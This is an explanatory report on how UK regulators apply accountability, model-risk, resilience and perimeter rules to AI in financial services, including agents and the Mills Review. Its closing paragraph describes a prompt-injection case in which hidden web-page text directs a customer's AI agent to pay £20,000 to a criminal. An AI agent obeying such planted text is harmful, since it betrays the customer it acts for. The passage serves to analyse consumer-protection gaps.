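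Managers also need records, because an investigation may begin years after a decision. Minutes showing that a manager questioned a test result and received an answer are better evidence than a signature on a long policy.

### Controls before a system goes live

Much of taking reasonable steps is setting up controls and making sure they work. The FCA's general rules require firms to have clear lines of responsibility and effective ways to manage risk, but they do not list compulsory controls for AI. The steps described here are common practice in managing models.

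A firm starts with an inventory of its AI systems. Each entry records what the system does, which customers it affects, where its data come from, which version is running and who owns it. The inventory should include AI inside products the firm buys, which is easy to miss. For example, a supplier may add a chatbot to customer service software in a routine update, giving the firm an AI system it did not decide to buy. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) recommends clear lines of accountability throughout a system's life, so a financial firm also has to name a new owner when the old one leaves.

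The firm then rates each system by risk. It considers how badly a mistake could hurt someone, how many people the system affects, how easily the firm can reverse a decision and how much the system does without a person's approval. The rating determines how much checking the system gets, so the firm should not leave the rating to the team that wants to launch quickly.

Before a firm uses a high-risk system, people who did not build it should examine the test results, try to make it fail, and decide whether to approve it and within what limits. They might approve a credit model only for loans up to £10,000. The firm also has to decide which later changes need new approval. Repeating every test after changing the colour of a button would waste time, but changing how the model processes income data could alter thousands of decisions.

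Data quality checks begin before approval and continue while the firm uses the system. A model can work as designed and still produce bad decisions if, for example, another system sends it monthly income in a field meant for annual income. Automatic checks can catch values that are missing, impossible or very different from last month's. They are less likely to catch a plausible but wrong value, such as an old salary, so staff also need to compare some records with the original documents.

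### When human review is real

Human review means a person checks an AI system's decisions and can overrule them. The review is a formality if the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to disagree. Suppose a bank gives each reviewer 300 refused loan applications in a seven-hour day. That leaves 84 seconds per application, enough to read the model's reason for the refusal but not to check a payslip or call the applicant.

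Even reviewers with enough time tend to accept a computer's recommendation, especially when it is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. A bank can reduce it by having reviewers decide some cases before they see the model's answer. The bank should also give them information the model did not use, since a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs may repeat its mistake.

The design of the work also affects reviewers' decisions. If agreeing with the model takes one click but overruling it takes a form and a supervisor's signature, reviewers will agree more often than they should. The same is likely if the bank measures them only by how many cases they finish.

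If reviewers overrule only 1% of a model's decisions, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be paying attention. To find out, the bank could mix 50 refusals it knows are wrong into a reviewer's ordinary cases. If the reviewer corrects only five, they are catching about 10% of such errors. With so few test cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, but even at 22% the reviewer would miss most errors.

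A person cannot review every decision that AI makes. A fraud model, for example, has to approve or block a card payment almost instantly, so staff can only check samples afterwards, adjust the model's settings and switch it off if necessary. The bank therefore has to give someone the authority to switch it off at any hour without waiting for a committee.

### Monitoring and reports to the board

A model's performance can decline when its customers or the economy change, even if nobody alters the model. A credit model trained on borrowers with cheap mortgages may misjudge them after interest rates rise. The firm sets limits for measures such as approval rates, errors and complaints, and names a person who must investigate when a measure crosses its limit.

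Credit models are hard to monitor because the bank sees only some of their mistakes. The bank sees missed payments when a model approves someone who cannot repay, but when the model refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no loan and so no repayment record to reveal the mistake. A model that becomes too strict can appear to improve, since fewer of its borrowers default.

The bank can also look for wrongful refusals by running the old and new versions of a model on the same applications and examining the cases where the results differ, or by asking experienced staff to reassess a sample of refusals. It could also lend to a small random sample of applicants whom the model narrowly refused and see whether they repay. This gives the most direct evidence, but the bank would still have to check that each person could afford the loan, and it would lose money on some of the loans.

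The board should receive the results in enough detail for directors to question them. A useful report might list the high-risk systems, any limits they crossed, overdue tests and unresolved problems, rather than just a page of green ratings.

The Consumer Duty already requires a firm's board to assess at least once a year whether retail customers are getting good outcomes. The FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024) reviewed how firms prepared their first assessments, and the FCA added examples for smaller firms in February 2026. A firm can cover its AI in the same assessment, but managers need more frequent reports because a faulty model can cause a lot of harm in a year.

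### A credit model that refuses sound applicants

Suppose a bank buys its credit model from a supplier and receives 10,000 loan applications a month, 1,000 of them from self-employed people. In January, the supplier emails the bank's technology team to say that the next version will take applicants' income from payroll records. Self-employed people usually have no payroll records, and the new version treats their missing income as zero.

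The technology team installs the update on 1 March after checking that it runs properly. The bank's policy does not require anyone to retest the model's decisions after an update that the supplier calls routine. Approvals for self-employed applicants fall from 550 a month to 250, and all 300 of the extra applicants refused each month could have afforded their loans.

The bank's overall approval rate falls from 60% to 57%. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than one percentage point, but the bank investigates only changes of five points or more, because the economy also affects the rate. If the bank had monitored self-employed people separately, the same threshold would have caught their 30-point fall. Reviewers confirm the refusals because their screens show the same zero income that the model used.

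On 1 April, the head of lending receives a report that mentions a rise in complaints from self-employed applicants, but takes no action. The bank discovers the fault on 1 June, after refusing 900 creditworthy applicants.

Banks don't have to lend to everyone who can repay, so refusing a good applicant is not in itself a breach. The FCA would probably have a stronger case that the bank had inadequate controls or failed to avoid foreseeable harm under the Consumer Duty.

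The head of lending is responsible for the decisions and received a warning. Buying the model from a supplier and relying on colleagues to test it may have been reasonable, but ignoring the complaints is harder to defend. An investigation at the start of April could have prevented up to 600 of the 900 refusals. If the complaints had appeared only on page 40 of a long report, the FCA would also have to consider whether a competent manager would have noticed them.

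The chief risk officer did not install the update and may never have heard of it, but was responsible for the bank's policy of relying on the supplier's description of an update to decide whether to retest the model. The policy might have been reasonable if the supplier's earlier updates had been harmless and the bank checked a sample of them. The policy would be much harder to defend if internal auditors had already criticised it.

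The chief operations officer's team had the email that explained the change. If the team had a procedure for passing such notices to the lending and risk departments, and one employee forgot to follow it, the officer may have taken reasonable steps. If there was no procedure, the officer has a weaker case for having done so, even if the email went to a junior employee.

In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new IT system, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its supplier properly. The case did not involve AI, but a bank that installs a supplier's AI model without adequate checks has a similar problem.

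The supplier wrote the faulty software, but its managers are outside the SMCR unless the supplier is itself a regulated firm. The bank may be able to claim compensation under its contract, but it remains responsible to the FCA for how it treats applicants. O'Hanlon reports that the FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, and this bank relied on its supplier to decide which updates were important.

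The FCA could find that two managers failed to take reasonable steps, or that every manager took them and only the bank was at fault. The chief executive might also have to explain why no one had overall responsibility for a change that affected three departments.

### The PRA's model risk principles

The PRA has written more specific expectations for some banks. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, sets out five principles for managing the risks of models, including those that use AI. They cover identifying and rating models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the risk from a model's weaknesses. These banks must also identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk.

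A bank that followed these principles would have been more likely to catch the faulty update, because it would have validated significant changes independently. It would also have had a named person accountable for the gap between departments, while the head of lending would still be accountable for the lending business.

SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, so it contains the PRA's expectations rather than rules. It covers only banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, which leaves out insurers, mortgage brokers and many smaller banks. *AI Governance for Financial Services* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) therefore overstates its force and reach by calling it "the foundation for AI model governance" and including it among the sources of enforceable requirements for financial firms. Firms outside its scope can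 still use its methods, but a broker with one bought-in chatbot has little need for a validation department.

Respondents to the 2022 discussion paper generally thought the PRA's principles, then still in draft, were sufficient for AI models. According to the Bank of England's summary, they also thought some parts needed strengthening or clarifying to address AI's particular characteristics.

### Do the FCA's findings make its expectations clear?

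The October findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects, according to David Rundle (2026), a partner at BCLP. His opinion article, *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, appeared in Investment Week on 18 November.

Other lawyers found the publication more useful. Latham & Watkins, for example, used an article in LawFuel to advise firms to compare their AI with the examples. A firm could discover this way that it has no inventory or that a system has no clear owner. Rundle's criticism is therefore too broad if it means the findings have no practical use.

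The criticism is stronger when applied to what the examples offer individual managers. A manager can learn from the examples that the FCA approves of a practice, but not whether it would be enough to count as reasonable steps or whether a cheaper alternative would do. In the case of the faulty credit model, the examples on testing across customer groups might have led the bank to monitor self-employed applicants separately, but they would not settle whether the chief risk officer's policy on updates was reasonable.

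More precise guidance could be excessive for a small broker if the FCA wrote it with large banks in mind, and managers might stop looking for problems it doesn't mention. But SS1/23 shows that a regulator can ask for a named senior manager and independent validation without writing AI-specific rules.

The FCA published its page on AI agents six days after Rundle's article and described the contents as its "expectations", a more direct word than "examples". There is no sign that the page was a reply to the article, and it covers AI agents rather than senior managers' duties in general.

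The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, is also preparing advice for senior managers. In June it asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" to help them adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026). The FSB cannot make rules for UK firms, so its final practices would affect a manager's duties under the SMCR only if the FCA or the PRA drew on them.

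## How should firms prepare for AI failures and dependence on suppliers?

A firm should assume its AI will sometimes fail and plan how to keep serving customers when it does. The same applies to AI it buys from a supplier, because a bank still has to process its customers' payments when a supplier has an outage.

News reports give only the themes of the FCA's resilience examples. EconoTimes mentions preparing for disruption and firms' responsibility for suppliers' AI, and O'Hanlon mentions the risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, so the existing rules are a better guide to the details.

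"Overreliance" could mean that a firm trusts a supplier's claims without checking them, as the bank with the faulty credit model did. It could also mean that a firm depends on a supplier so heavily that it can't operate when the supplier fails, a problem that careful checking alone does not solve.

### What the rules require

The operational resilience rules in SYSC 15A apply to banks, building societies, insurers, payment firms and "enhanced" firms. They do not cover a typical mortgage broker, although a broker still has a general duty to manage its risks.

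An important business service is one that customers receive, such as the ability to make payments, and whose disruption could cause them intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. TLT explain that the rules extend to a firm's use of AI where it supports such a service. They would therefore usually cover a fraud model, because payments may depend on it, but not a tool that summarises meetings.

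For each important service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption to the service that can be tolerated. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The tolerance depends on when the harm to customers becomes intolerable, which may be sooner than the firm's engineers can fix the system.

The firm then maps the service by recording the people, processes, technology, premises and information it needs. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* (2026) advises firms to include their cloud providers, model providers and data vendors. The suppliers' own suppliers are harder to find. For example, a bank may buy a fraud tool from a small company that uses another company's language model, which runs on a third company's cloud. If each company's part works 99.9% of the time and their failures are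 unrelated, the tool works only about 99.7% of the time. It would fail for roughly 26 hours a year, compared with about nine hours for any one part alone.

Scenario testing checks whether the firm can stay within its tolerance. An outage is the simplest scenario because staff notice it quickly. A model may keep running but give worse answers after an update or a cyberattack, so the firm has to test how soon it would notice. In another scenario, the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws the model, and the firm needs a permanent replacement.

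Herrington Carmichael's *FCA Approach to AI* also points to the outsourcing rules in SYSC 8. Under these rules, a firm that outsources an important function remains responsible for it, must supervise the supplier, and must be able to end the arrangement without harming its service to customers. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation for an outage, but this would not prevent delays to customers' payments.

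Firms find it hard to apply resilience requirements to specific uses of AI, according to Freshfields. One difficulty is deciding how much of a service must continue without AI, since a slower or less accurate version may be good enough for a few hours.

### A fraud system that stops working

In this invented example, a bank's software flags 1,000 payments an hour as possible fraud and holds them. A supplier's AI system reviews each alert and releases or blocks the payment. The bank's impact tolerance for payments is four hours, after which no more than 500 may still be waiting for review.

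The supplier's system fails at noon. The bank's 30 fraud analysts can each clear ten alerts an hour, so together they clear 300 of the 1,000 that arrive, and the queue grows by 700 an hour. By 4pm, 2,800 payments are waiting. Many are genuine and may include wages or a house deposit, but releasing them all would also release the fraudulent ones.

The disruption also lasts longer than the outage. If the supplier's system comes back at 4pm and can handle only the usual 1,000 new alerts an hour, the analysts will need more than nine hours to clear the backlog.

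The bank could prepare in several ways:

| Plan | Payments waiting after four hours | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| No extra preparation | 2,800 | No |
| 40 more analysts, who start after one hour | 1,600 | No |
| A second AI supplier, which takes over after one hour | 0 | Yes |
| A simpler backup model, which starts immediately | 400 | Yes |

**Fallback staffing** depends least on technology, and analysts can handle unusual cases. But if the extra analysts took an hour to start, the bank would need about 77 of them, all trained and on call at any time, to meet its tolerance. Few banks would pay for that many people to wait for a rare outage, though they could train staff from other teams to help.

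**A second supplier** would clear the queue fastest. It would handle all new alerts from 1pm, so by 3:20pm the analysts could clear the 700 already waiting. The bank would have to pay for both services, keep both connected to its payment systems and test both models, since the second may block different payments. It must also check whether the two suppliers use the same cloud or underlying model, because if they do, both could fail together.

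**A simpler backup model** could run on the bank's own computers. It might release small payments to people the customer has paid before and leave the rest to staff. If it releases 600 of every 1,000 flagged payments, analysts get 400 an hour and can clear 300, so the queue grows by only 100 an hour. Ten more analysts would stop it growing. But the backup is less accurate. If 1% of the 2,400 payments it releases in four hours are frauds, 24 fraudulent payments would go through, and the supplier's AI might have stopped most of them. The bank would also have to update the model as criminals change their methods.

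For an outage of a few hours, the backup model with ten extra analysts is probably the best value. If the supplier went out of business, the bank would need a new supplier, because losses from the less accurate backup model would build up over weeks.

### What firms have told the FCA about suppliers

On 24 April 2026, the FCA published findings from the 2025 discussions of its Cyber Coordination Group, where firms discuss cyber risks, after engaging with around 140 firms. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA said firms find it challenging to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit their own risk frameworks. For example, a bank may require its security team to approve any AI that handles customer data, but not know that a supplier has added AI to a product the bank already uses.

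Wiles reports in *FCA publishes good practice examples from Cyber Coordination Group* that the group's main recommendations included clearer contracts and more transparency about supply chains, especially where AI is involved. Members also stressed including key suppliers in tests of how a firm responds to and recovers from an incident. The bank in the illustration could require its supplier by contract to report outages within 15 minutes, name the companies whose models and cloud the supplier uses, and take part in an annual test.

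The group also found that live and sandbox tests reveal practical problems that discussion exercises can miss. For example, managers may agree in a meeting that analysts will take over from the AI, but discover when they switch it off during a quiet hour that the analysts can't see the held payments without it. The group recommended that senior managers take an active part in exercises and that firms manage AI within their existing risk frameworks. The FCA said it was not adding any expectations.

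Dependence on suppliers was already a concern in the group's 2024 discussions. Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes cyber resilience insights* reports that firms increasingly relied on suppliers to deliver important business services and stay within their impact tolerances. Firms also found it hard to manage resilience practices and requirements that differed between countries.

Small firms may struggle to follow this advice. A large bank can negotiate its contract with a cloud company, but a small insurer usually has to accept the standard terms and is unlikely to persuade the company to join a test.

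### How much firms depend on suppliers

The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that suppliers provide a growing share of firms' AI. According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among high-materiality systems, those most important to the firm, the share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%.

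High-materiality systems fell from 16% of all reported systems to about 7%, but their number increased, so the total must have more than doubled. Firms seem to have added many AI tools of lower importance while buying more of their most important systems from suppliers.

Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for AI they had built themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. This is some evidence for the FCA's concern about overreliance, although relying on a supplier's assurances can be reasonable for a low-risk tool.

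Supervising suppliers was also the most common difficulty in governing AI. In the survey, 54% of respondents had trouble applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models, and 49% had trouble overseeing systems that third parties provide or strongly influence. Respondents most often named security and resilience concerns as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI (40%), followed by limited transparency (34%).

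Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of firms reported ten systems or fewer. The share of systems that come from suppliers therefore mainly reflects a few heavy users. The figures on knowledge and governance are shares of respondents, so they better represent typical firms.

### Why no single firm can remove the risk

If many firms use the same supplier, one failure can disrupt them all at once. Suppose ten banks each use a fraud system that fails on one day in 1,000. If they used ten separate suppliers whose failures were unrelated, they would almost never all have an outage on the same day, but if they shared one supplier, every outage would affect all ten.

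Each bank faces the same risk in both cases, one day in 1,000, so it has little reason to prefer the first arrangement. But customers are much worse off in the second. When only one bank can't make payments, many of its customers can use an account or card from another, which they can't do if every bank has the same problem.

If ten banks use the same AI supplier, one can protect itself by switching to a less popular supplier, but the other nine will still fail together if the original supplier fails. The new supplier may also be less reliable, which would increase the bank's risk. A small bank might not be able to find a separate supplier, because many AI products use the same few models and cloud companies.

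The banks' backup plans can also conflict. Suppose each of the ten banks plans to send its 1,000 alerts an hour to the same second supplier, which can handle only 4,000. Each plan works when a bank tests it alone, but in a shared outage the supplier could serve only four of the banks.

Firms that share a model may also make the same mistakes, even without an outage. If one lender wrongly refuses an applicant, every other lender using the same model could do so too. Investment firms that rely on the same model might all sell the same shares at once. Buzzacott lists such correlated behaviour among the questions firms should consider. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, an April 2025 paper on AI, describes a stable financial system as one that "absorbs rather than amplifies shocks", and many firms selling together would amplify a shock.

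In the 2024 survey, the three largest providers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Concentration was therefore highest in cloud services, which many AI models need to run.

Ropes & Gray note that the FCA raised similar concerns in March 2026 about asset managers and other buy-side firms, which rely heavily on third parties for important services. In the 2026 survey, 40% of firms rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

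The trade body techUK argues that UK finance doesn't need to own its technology to be "sovereign", and that capability, control and choice matter more. It represents technology companies, which have an interest in this argument. But domestic ownership would not solve the problem of shared dependence, because if ten banks used one British supplier, its failure would still affect all ten.

### The critical third parties regime

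The critical third parties regime lets financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the UK financial system. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a company only after the Treasury designates it. When the Treasury Committee reported in January 2026, the Treasury had not designated any companies. The committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

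The Treasury has since designated four companies:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL;
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited;
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Ltd;
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited.

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026. According to Wraight, Nikhil Rathi of the FCA said that one provider's failure could spread through the whole financial system if thousands of firms depend on it.

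The regime allows regulators to examine a supplier's resilience directly, which a small bank could not do. They can require information and tests from the supplier, and can see how many firms depend on it. But their oversight concerns resilience, so a lender would not learn from it whether a supplier's credit model is fair. Designation is not FCA authorisation, and firms still have to do their own checks and make their own backup plans.

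The designations only partly meet the Committee's recommendation. All four companies sell access to AI models through their cloud services, but none is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that buys a model directly from one of those developers uses a supplier outside the regime, even if the model runs on a designated company's cloud.

The Committee also recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI. In a stress test, regulators describe a crisis and examine how firms would cope. They could, for example, ask every large bank to assume that the same AI provider had failed for two days. Regulators would then see whether the banks were all relying on the same backup supplier, which no bank could discover by testing alone.

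### Cyberattacks that use advanced AI

AI can also disrupt firms that do not use it, because attackers can use it to find weaknesses in the firms' software. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos findings, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement urging firms to strengthen their cyber resilience against risks from the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models.

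The law firm Ropes & Gray says the joint statement brings together existing messages and is not intended to create new expectations. It says the statement also offers a structured way to assess how well firms have prepared, and makes clear that they should no longer treat cyber resilience as separate from AI governance. A firm could therefore have excellent controls on its own AI and still be unprepared for attackers who use AI.

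Ropes & Gray also cite the National Cyber Security Centre's count of 204 nationally significant cyberattacks. The count covers the whole economy and does not show how many attackers used AI, so it is better evidence of the general cyber threat than of the risk from frontier models.

In June, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body that works with the authorities, published guidance on these models. The group warned that some of them shorten the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). If attackers once needed a month to exploit a flaw and now need a day, a bank that installs security updates every two weeks could be attacked before it installs the fix.

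According to A&O Shearman, the FCA's September review of frontier AI and cyber resilience found that AI was already discovering vulnerabilities faster than firms could respond, and that the main difficulty was firms' organisational readiness. A better AI tool for finding flaws does little good if a firm can't fix the ones it already knows about.

According to Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA wants firms to ask where delays are likely in confirming flaws and in testing and installing fixes, and whether they take their important business services into account when deciding what to fix first. The FCA also suggests considering how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw or combine it with others, and whether other controls already limit the damage. By these criteria, a moderate flaw in an internet-facing payment system may be more urgent than a severe one in an isolated archive.

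Installing a security fix quickly can break the system it is meant to protect. A bank that installs a fix within an hour may stop its own payments, but testing it for two weeks gives attackers time to use the flaw. The bank could install the fix on a small part of the system first and keep the previous version ready, so that it can reverse the change within its impact tolerance.

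## How do the expectations apply to AI agents and general-purpose chatbots?

A bank is responsible for its chatbot or AI agent under the same FCA rules that apply to its other systems. A technology company that offers a similar tool to the public may have no duties to the FCA, because its service may fall outside the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not.

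The October publication has no separate heading for AI agents, and accounts of it from that month mention no examples about them. But on 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA had outlined good and poor practice and said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA modified the October page the next morning. It may have added examples about agents there or published them separately.

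Some agents work for firms. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trying out agents for customer-facing tasks, and that NatWest was testing agents for investigating complaints. Personal agents work for customers and often come from technology companies. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) gives Meta's Muse as an example.

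### The FCA's page on AI agents

The FCA set out its expectations for agents on 24 November, in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. It said AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). According to the fullest account, Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

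The FCA expects a regulated firm to show that it understands how autonomous an agent is, what risks the agent creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. This includes agents bought from suppliers. Firms must also communicate transparently about agents, according to O’Hanlon (2026) in *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*.

Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. A bank needs to know when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on. A bank that refuses all agents could shut out a disabled customer who relies on one to use its website.

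Technology providers have to work out whether their agents do anything that needs authorisation, which may include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. Parliament decides which activities need authorisation, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an app that starts by presenting financial information may later gain functions that require authorisation. The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models produce, and to back those disclaimers with operational safeguards.

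The FCA appears to expect the same of social media platforms that plan to launch agents as it does of technology providers. The rules on financial promotions are probably the most relevant to these platforms, since a platform's agent might recommend an investment that an advertiser is paying to promote.

The FCA said it will use its powers if companies offer regulated services without authorisation. It is also planning an Agentic Policy Sprint, an event for firms, policymakers and technology providers. It had not set a date when Stan (2026) reported on the page in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*.

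An agent that shops, pays and shares personal data can come under several sets of laws at once, so the FCA works on agents with the competition, data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement published on 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. The four regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November. Loosemore quotes their complaint that companies' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open".

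### The Mills Review

The FCA's Board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how advances in AI could transform retail financial services. He launched the review in January 2026 and invited responses until 24 February, according to the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*. He asked how AI might develop, how it could affect markets, firms and consumers, and how regulators might need to change.

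The FCA published Mills's 147-page report on 6 July. Looking ahead to 2030 and beyond, Mills expected AI to change how firms operate, how consumers make decisions, who holds market power, and how criminals commit fraud and cyberattacks. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* explains that agents may come between firms and their customers, which would give an advantage to whoever controls the agent. A bank with an excellent savings account could lose business if popular agents do not recommend the account.

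Mills used a "spectrum of autonomy" to describe how a person's role changes as AI does more. TLT list five roles, which moving savings can illustrate:

- **Operator:** the customer uses AI as a tool, for example to calculate interest.
- **Collaborator:** the customer and the AI search for accounts together.
- **Consultant:** the AI compares accounts and recommends one, with guidance from the customer.
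- **Approver:** the AI prepares the transfer and the customer authorises it.
- **Observer:** the AI moves money within agreed limits while the customer monitors it.

Mills found the existing framework sound overall. He thought the SMCR could work while people act as operators, collaborators or consultants. Once they only approve or observe, it may become hard to identify who was responsible for a decision.

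### What consumers told the FCA

The FCA commissioned a survey of 5,026 users of retail financial services in April, which seems to be the source of the review's consumer figures. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, 16% of consumers said they used AI to help with their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain and compare information. TLT report that 45% saw no benefit from AI in financial services, and that they were generally older and on lower incomes.

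One in five people surveyed said they would probably or definitely use an agent that acts within limits they set. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* puts this at 11 million UK adults. The figure is a rough guide to demand, because people often do not do what they say they would in surveys.

Consumers worried most about misuse of their data (68%), a lack of protection if something goes wrong (67%) and the power of a few large organisations (65%). When the survey described someone getting advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool, only 40% of respondents correctly said that there was no formal route to redress, EconoTimes reports.

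A smaller FCA survey on 24 July covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information. These results cannot represent the whole population, but new investors are the most likely to need protection from bad advice.

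### The seven recommendations

Mills addressed his recommendations to the FCA's Board.

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter | Review the use of general-purpose models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and consider asking the government for stronger powers |
| Strengthen coordination and oversight | Work with other authorities on matters such as resilience, data, competition and security |
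| Monitor the move to autonomous models | Clarify how the Consumer Duty and the SMCR apply, and improve how firms manage model risk |
| Expand the AI Lab | Give the FCA its own ability to evaluate models, so that it relies less on assessments by firms and suppliers |
| Lay the foundations for agentic finance | Set expectations for agents' identity, consent, control and liability |
| Use AI agents in supervision | Help the FCA supervise individual firms and watch for risks across the system |
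| Develop a public-interest AI service | Give consumers free and reliable financial information, guidance and support |

In October the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator was building six of the seven into its current work. It is unclear which one the FCA left out, but the free public service is the most likely, since it would need public funding and A&O Shearman doubted that the FCA had made the business case for it.

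### Where the perimeter review stands

Mills recommended that the FCA review the perimeter within three to six months of his report, between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. A&O Shearman say the FCA will do this, while TLT describe it as a recommendation. The FCA did not appear to have published any findings by early December, although the later date had not yet passed. The November page on agents explains the current perimeter and does not propose a new one.

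The FCA cannot itself change which activities are regulated, because the Treasury defines them in legislation, which Parliament can approve or reject. If the FCA recommends a change in January, companies may therefore wait years for it to take effect, as they did for the law on "buy now, pay later" credit.

### When does information become regulated advice?

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business needs authorisation or an exemption to carry on a regulated activity in the UK. The Regulated Activities Order lists most of these activities, and separate regulations cover payments. Whether a service falls inside the regulatory perimeter depends on what the business does, so the same chatbot can be inside it for some conversations but not others.

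| What the tool does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Explains what an investment fund is | Information, which needs no authorisation |
| Says a named fund is a good one to buy | May be regulated advice |
| Says a named fund suits the user's age and income | Probably regulated advice |
| Recommends an ordinary savings account | Not regulated investment advice |
| Collects data from a user's bank accounts and displays it | Probably a regulated account information service |
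| Orders a payment from a user's bank account | Probably a regulated payment service |
| Introduces a borrower to a lender | Probably credit broking |

A company without authorisation can give regulated investment advice by commenting on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if it knows nothing about the customer. The definition is narrower for most authorised firms, which generally give regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, meaning one they present as suitable for the customer or base on the customer's circumstances.

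According to EconoTimes, the FCA says general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under it. This is a workable rule of thumb, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot that remembers a user's age, salary and debts and then names a suitable fund, because a financial adviser who did the same would need authorisation. The FCA acknowledges that a language model's reliance on personalised context raises complex legal questions, and no UK court appears to have settled them.

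### What does a customer lose outside the perimeter?

Suppose a customer asks her bank's chatbot whether she can close a fixed-term savings account early without a penalty. The chatbot wrongly answers yes, so she closes the account and loses £150. The Consumer Duty requires the bank to give her information she can rely on and to support her when something goes wrong. If the bank rejects her complaint, she can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order the bank to compensate her.

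If she gets the same wrong answer from a general-purpose chatbot, the Duty probably does not apply and the ombudsman probably cannot consider her complaint. If the chatbot's provider went out of business, she could not claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which can pay customers when an authorised firm fails. She still has rights under contract, consumer and data protection law, but these are often weaker when a service is free, and she might have to go to court to enforce them.

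A customer is in a better legal position if the provider carried on a regulated activity without authorisation. Doing so can be a criminal offence, and the customer can often recover money paid under the resulting agreement. But she would have to show that the activity needed authorisation, which is uncertain for personalised chatbots.

### An agent that moves savings to a worse account

In this invented case, a customer has £20,000 in an easy-access account that pays 4.5% a year. She tells a personal AI agent from a technology company to keep her savings in the account with the best rate. The agent opens an account in her name at another bank, which advertises 4.8%, and moves the money. It misses a condition that cuts the rate to 2% after three months, and it does not check the rate again. Over a year she earns about £540, which is £360 less than the £900 she would have earned in her original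 account.

The customer consented to the agent moving her money, but "the best rate" could mean the highest rate today or the most interest over a year. She could have been clearer, for example by asking it to compare the total interest over 12 months. According to Business Quarter, the FCA's consumer guidance describes two ways to control an agent: approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. Approval might not have helped, because she would have seen an offer of 4.8% and probably said yes.

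**Payment authorisation.** RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* explains the two main ways UK customers can get a payment back from their bank. The first covers payments the customer did not authorise. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, customers can consent in advance instead of approving each payment. This customer told the agent to move her savings, and the money went to an account in her name, so the bank can argue that she authorised the payment. The second reimburses victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. It does not apply because no criminal was involved, so neither route covers her loss.

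The outcome is less certain if a criminal deceives the agent. Suppose hidden text on a web page tells the agent to send the £20,000 to a criminal's account. The customer let the agent move her savings but did not clearly consent to that payment. The fraud rules refer to deceiving "a consumer", and RUSI point out that the rules do not specify what happens when a criminal deceives software instead.

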